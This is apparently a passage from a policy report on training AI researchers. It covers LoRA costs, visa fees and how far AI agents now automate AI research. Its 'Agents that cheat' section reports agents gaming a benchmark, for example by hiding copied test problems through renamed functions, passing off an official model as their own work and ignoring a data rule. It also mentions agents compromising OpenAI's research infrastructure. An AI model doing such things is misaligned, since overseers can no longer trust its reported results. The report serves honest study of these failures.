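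The service keeps its costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For one square table of parameters $W$, with $d$ rows and columns, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Training adjusts only the $2dr$ numbers in $B$ and $A$, instead of the $d^2$ numbers in $W$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 32, that means about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. Several customers can share one copy of the large model because each needs only a separate $B$ and $A$.

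*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training an 8-billion-parameter model, so training on 100 million tokens would cost $44. Tinker charges separately for reading prompts and generating answers. Huynh, who writes for a cloud company, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting chips directly, but that it is cheap for short experiments and some very large models. These include the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. Few people outside the large companies could have practised on a model of that size before.

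Tinker's users choose their own data and rewards, so they can make mistakes such as setting a reward that the model can easily hack. Failed runs are cheap enough that users can try again, which makes the service a good way to learn post-training. It teaches little about running a cluster and nothing about pre-training. Many employers won't mind, because one team of infrastructure engineers at Thinking Machines can serve hundreds of customers who would otherwise each need their own team. There is no public evidence yet on how many users go on to post-training jobs.

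### Public compute for universities

Governments can also give universities computing time. The Council of Economic Advisers mentions the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot that the US National Science Foundation launched to improve researchers' access to compute. Such programmes might persuade some academics to stay, since industry's computing resources are one reason their colleagues leave.

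How an agency divides the compute matters as much as the total. If it splits $100 million among 1,000 projects, each gets $100,000, enough for useful fine-tuning experiments but not for a long pre-training run. The same money would pay for about 180 runs like SmolLM3's, or 36 runs of the recipe for the largest Olmo 3 model. It might not pay for even one frontier model, which the Council noted in early 2025 could cost more than $100 million to train.

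To teach pre-training, an agency would have to give a few groups large blocks of computing time and disappoint many others. That is politically awkward, and a failed run would be expensive and embarrassing. But the K2-Horizon team has shown that a university can train a very large model when it has the chips. An instructor could show students the loss curve from that project's logs up to a spike, ask whether they would intervene, and then show them what happened. This would be far cheaper than another run, though students wouldn't experience the pressure of deciding during a live run.

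### Immigration

Immigration can bring a country experienced engineers within months, because another country has already trained them. It doesn't increase the world's total, except when someone moves from a place without large computing clusters to one where they can practise on them.

The United States depends heavily on foreign researchers. Non-citizens earned 59% of its AI-related PhDs in 2022, according to the Council. Over half of those who had left the country said immigration problems were relevant to their decision.

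In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. Brown Immigration Law's *Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit* explains that people already in the country could generally switch to an H-1B without incurring the fee. An American lab could therefore hire a foreign graduate of Stanford without paying it, but would have to pay to bring in a researcher from Zurich.

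The courts have since blocked the fee, though the dispute continues. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the fee anyway, until September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). A California judge has also struck down the policies that put it into effect (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). But Littler's *Appellate court pauses $100,000 H-1B fee policy* notes that another judge had upheld the fee and that an appeal in that case was pending in Washington.

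In August 2026 the government also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000 visas (USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026)). This fee would apply to the Stanford graduate as well. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly 85,000 times the fee, so the government seems to assume that employers will still use every visa.

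Frontier companies would probably keep hiring. A one-off payment of about $100,000 is a tenth of what a typical researcher there earns in a year, but two-thirds of a year's pay at a start-up or non-profit that offers $150,000. The visa lottery now also favours rich employers, because new rules improve the odds for highly paid recruits and reduce them for lower-paid ones, including entry-level workers (Akin Gump, *Major H-1B Visa Changes*, 2025). Well-known researchers can often use the visa for people of extraordinary ability instead. The rules are therefore unlikely to stop OpenAI from hiring a famous engineer, but they could stop a small lab from hiring a promising junior engineer.

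China is trying to keep its researchers and bring others home. Interface links these efforts to the falling share of Chinese-trained people in several foreign AI workforces, though it can't separate their effect from that of better jobs in China. China had two of the 25 most productive AI research institutions in 2019 and six in 2022, according to the Council. China also awarded 99% more science and engineering PhDs than the United States in 2022, up from 65% more in 2018. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do more to enlarge the worldwide pool than any change in migration, because each large training run they start gives more people practice.

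### Who gets to practise on a large run?

The table compares the main routes. Its costs leave out the time of teachers and mentors.

| Route | What it mainly teaches | Time | Cost | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Research methods | About five years | Several years of funding | About half of computer science PhDs from 2020 went into industry |
| MATS | Safety research with a small compute budget | 12 weeks, longer for some | $40,800 per extra fellow in the 2026 appeal, probably more now | About 80% of alumni in safety or security, by its own count |
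| Anthropic Fellows | Experiments on publicly available models | Four months | About $125,000 per fellow | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Free courses and Tinker | Post-training, especially data and rewards | Weeks to months | From tens of dollars per experiment | No data on later jobs |
| Public compute in large blocks | Pre-training at moderate scale | Months | About $550,000 to $2.75 million per run | Few examples |
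| Immigration | Nothing directly | Months | About $100,000 per person if the fees survive | Moves experience between countries |

None of these routes is a cheap way to get practice on a frontier training run. The cheapest way is to join a run that a company is already paying for. If each leader on the run had a deputy who saw the same data and took part in the same decisions, the company could prepare twice as many people for little more than the deputies' salaries.

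But the company may not want to train deputies, because a deputy who has learned the job can take that knowledge to a competitor. In many professions, trainees compensate employers for this risk by accepting low pay for a few years, as junior doctors do. Frontier companies compete for promising beginners too, so they can't easily offer low pay. A company may therefore train only as many deputies as it needs, even if the industry would benefit from more.

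### Ten engineers or ten leaders

Some invented but plausible numbers show how much harder it is to add people who can lead a frontier pre-training run than to add post-training engineers. Suppose $N$ people each need to take part in $k$ practice runs. If there are $r$ runs a year with room for $s$ trainees on each, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{Nk}{rs}$$

provided that nobody has to be on two runs at once.

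Suppose ten good software engineers who want to learn post-training each spend four months on a fellowship like Anthropic's, then join a lab that does 12 post-training runs a year. Five trainees can work on each run, because each trainee can take charge of a different specialist model. If everyone needs to work on three runs, the practice takes $10 \times 3 / (12 \times 5)$, or half a year, which brings the total to ten months.

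The fellowships cost $1.25 million, and half a year's pay at the junior rate of $350,000 adds $1.75 million. If each trainee's part of a run costs as much as the 21-day run for Olmo 3.1 Think, thirty of these add $6.75 million, for a total of just under $10 million. Shorter runs would cost less, and AI agents might reduce the time or number of people needed.

Suppose ten people experienced in pre-training want to learn to lead it, and each needs to be a deputy on two frontier runs. A company with two such runs a year, and room for two deputies on each, would take $10 \times 2 / (2 \times 2)$, or five years, to train all ten. If each earns $1 million during their year as a deputy, their pay comes to $10 million, almost the same as the total for the post-training engineers. Ten companies could finish in a year by training one person each, but they are competitors and have little reason to coordinate.

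A funder that didn't want to depend on them would have to pay for the runs. Creating twenty deputy places, with two per run, would take ten runs, which would cost $1 billion at $100 million each. Ten runs the size of Olmo 3's largest would cost $27.5 million in total and could take place at the same time. People who had led two of those could probably manage a larger, well-documented model, judging by how quickly Arcee scaled up. They would be less prepared for a run larger than any that developers have described publicly.

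A single lab could use ten more post-training engineers, since it can divide their work, but it would have little use for ten more pre-training leaders, because only a few people can make the final decisions on each run. Those leaders would be most useful at ten different organisations, provided each had enough compute for a frontier run. A public evaluator could employ some of the leaders without a place at such an organisation, because investigating how a company trained its model requires a smaller cluster.

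## Checking how much of the work AI systems now do

Training more people takes months or years, and AI systems could ease the shortage sooner by doing the work. But engineers spend much of their time on jobs that many people could do, so AI can take over a large share of a lab's work without easing the shortage. To end it, AI would have to diagnose failing runs or choose a data mix well enough for a lab to manage with fewer experienced people. Researchers can test for this by having an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, run a training job unsupervised. They can also look at how companies use agents and whom they still hire.

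### Agents that post-train a model

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise a small pre-trained model's score on one test. They supplied no training data, starter code or settings. The agent could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Pairing four models with seven tests gave 28 jobs, each costing up to about $30 in chip time.

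In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on 203,000 examples. That attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and trained again on 30,000. The score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and using Claude cost $4.62. A junior engineer might have made the same mistake and recovered similarly.

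The human baseline is the post-trained version of each model that its developer released. These versions averaged 51.1%, compared with 7.5% for the same models before post-training. The comparison with the agent is uneven because official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours and must produce a model that is good at many things. The agent had far less compute but only one test to aim at.

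To combine the tests, Rank and colleagues gave test $i$ a weight of

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores are those of the official and untrained versions. A test on which official post-training adds little therefore counts for more. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the simple average of the shares it closes on the seven tests.

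Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the first results, published in March 2026. It scored 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 9.9%. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the agents' improvement came from teaching models to answer in the right format, and Rank and colleagues expected that this alone could raise scores to around 30%.

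*TrainExplorer* gives newer results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. On that model, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%.

| Results | Untrained model | Leading general-purpose agent | Official version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, average of four models | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |
| November 2026, Qwen3-4B only | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% | 79% |

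Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the others, so the table probably overstates the progress. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% at calling software functions, compared with 84% for the official version, but 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2%. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the best agents can probably do better now.

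The jobs mostly tested skills that were already easy to learn. In the March results, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, in a third of its jobs. A ten-hour job on one chip can't show whether an agent would recognise a hidden fault two days into a run on hundreds of chips.

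### Agents that cheat

A separate AI model checked the agents' work for cheating, and any job it flagged received the untrained model's score. In the extended round of testing, it raised 23 flags against five agents. Opus 4.6, the best performer, had 12 flags in 84 jobs. In one case, Opus copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up after several failed attempts and submitted Alibaba's official version of the model as its own work.

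GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. It wrote early on that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data, then used them for that several hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

A lab that selects the best of many attempts makes the problem worse. If one attempt in seven involves cheating, as with Opus 4.6, and a lab runs ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one cheats is

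$$1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{10} \approx 79\%$$

A model trained on the test answers will tend to score highest, so the lab is likely to pick it. Agents therefore reduce the work of training a model but add to the work of checking it. A careful beginner can catch crude copying, but someone who knows what a plausible result looks like is more likely to catch subtler cases.

### What Anthropic means by "led"

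Companies use much better agents for real research than those in the March test. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The figure was over 80% in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic also estimates, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, which is one step short of full autonomy. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

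IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the level of automation.

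Claude was therefore rating work done by Claude, and it might mistake a confident work log for a finished job or miss advice that a colleague gave in person. The same method produced the figures for February and August, so the rise is more believable than the exact level, unless records of AI work also became more complete between those months. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not show whether Claude led the scarce work, because a person may have spent an hour choosing the experiment that Claude then spent two days running.

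### Other measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

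High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. But the agents were apparently very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. Some of that help must have come from experienced engineers, so AI seems to be replacing a fairly scarce skill here.

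Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a measured gap on a research problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This result is impressive, but the problem had a clear score, which a lab choosing the design of its next large model has to wait months to get.

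An increase in code or agent hours doesn't necessarily produce a proportional increase in research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

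The best outside estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

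Anthropic had been more cautious in August, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements are about different things, since a company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI assistance.

### What happens to the work that stays human

Suppose AI makes a fraction $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole speeds up by

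$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the overall speedup is $S = 1/(0.2+0.08)$, or about 3.6. A project that took 100 days would take 28, with 20 of them spent on the part people do. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

| Share of work that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed-up of the whole | People's part as a share of the new total |
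|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 97% |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 34% |

Engineers who are good at the remaining part become more valuable. An engineer who could do it in 16 days instead of 20 used to shorten the project by 4%, and now shortens it by 14%. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. It has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review held up the work once Claude was writing most of the code.

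Whether the shortage eases depends on who can do the work that AI still can't. If any competent engineer can do it, AI has freed four-fifths of everyone's time, and a lab can do the same research with far fewer people or much more research with the same staff. But if the remaining work is the final choice of architecture and data, which few people have experience making, projects will have to wait for those people. Their pay should then rise while demand for other engineers weakens. Agents could also reduce the supply of future leaders by taking over the small trials that beginners now learn from.

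Faster work also doesn't bring equally faster progress, because experiments need compute and training runs take time. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. That gain was fourfold, so the estimate implies about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both numbers and guesses that about five times would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of people's work,

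$$P = S^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln S_2}$$

where $S_2$ is the speed-up needed to double progress. A 3.6-fold speed-up then brings 1.7 times the progress on Redwood Research's guess and 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate. METR's figures, a doubling with 80% of the increase due to AI, come to about 1.8 times. They fit Redwood Research's guess better, but nobody has measured $\lambda$.

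The calculation also assumes that the human part of the work is fixed, which may be wrong. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. If agents also learn to make the final decisions, the remaining scarcity would disappear. The rise from 51% to 64% on next-step choices suggests they are moving in that direction, though it covers decisions within a research session and not the design of a whole model.

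### Are companies hiring fewer researchers?

If AI were already removing the shortage, frontier companies should be advertising fewer research jobs and paying less to fill them. In March 2026, research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, which might look like the start of this. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings at OpenAI for work on its own chips, or 3% of its open roles. That implies about 700 open roles in total, only about 50 of them in research.

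But research's share of job openings fell partly because other hiring grew. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. For example, if a company's total openings double while research's share falls from 10% to 7%, the company is advertising 40% more research jobs. The timing is an even bigger problem, because Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development in February. Openings in early March can't show the effect of a change that mostly came later.

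Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of both companies' job postings, which it last updated on 25 November 2026. Someone could use it to count junior and senior research openings each month. A fall in junior openings alone would suggest that agents are doing beginners' work, while a fall in both would be better evidence that the shortage is ending.

For now, companies are still bidding for senior people. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer from Google in June, and Anthropic's pay was still very high in the third quarter, when Claude was already writing most of the code. The bottleneck calculation predicts this if judgement remains scarce. It would also happen if employers had more money, and some researchers may be moving now because they fear losing their bargaining power.

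### Who gets the best agents?

Some of the ability to post-train models is clearly spreading. At post-training Qwen3-4B, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 30.3%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 30.8%, though Moonshot has far less compute than Anthropic. Researchers have also published ways to organise an agent's work, such as keeping a shared record of which datasets helped. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks for training a model to do post-training. A small company that wants a specialist model can increasingly use an agent instead of hiring.

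Frontier companies, however, can use a new model on their own research before anyone else can buy it. The typical OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $160 in July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, their head start was at most about six weeks, because the public had the model by early September.

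If a company has a new model for $m$ months before release, and it makes research $s$ times as fast as the public model does, the company gains

$$m(s-1)$$

months of extra progress from each generation. With six weeks and a 1.5-fold advantage, that is about three weeks. Rivals might make it up by copying. A year of exclusive use at the same advantage would be worth six months, twice the lag of the best open-weight model. Tests that delay a release for safety reasons can therefore widen a company's lead if its staff keep using the model. OpenAI also restricted internal use after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, which reduces that advantage.

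Agents are also expensive. The typical OpenAI researcher used $600 worth of agents per working day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 a year. The heaviest users, the top tenth, used over $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. A start-up with 20 researchers would pay $3 million a year to match the typical OpenAI researcher. Matching the heaviest users would cost $35 million a year, well above the $20 million Arcee spent on all its pre-training. OpenAI doesn't have to charge itself a profit margin. The Rundown AI adds that smaller labs would still need good workflows, money for repeated experiments and enough people to supervise the agents.

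Companies are starting to protect what they know about organising research around agents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying such details could help its rivals move faster. A rival may have to hire someone who has worked at Anthropic to learn how it organises this research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how large an advantage this knowledge gives.
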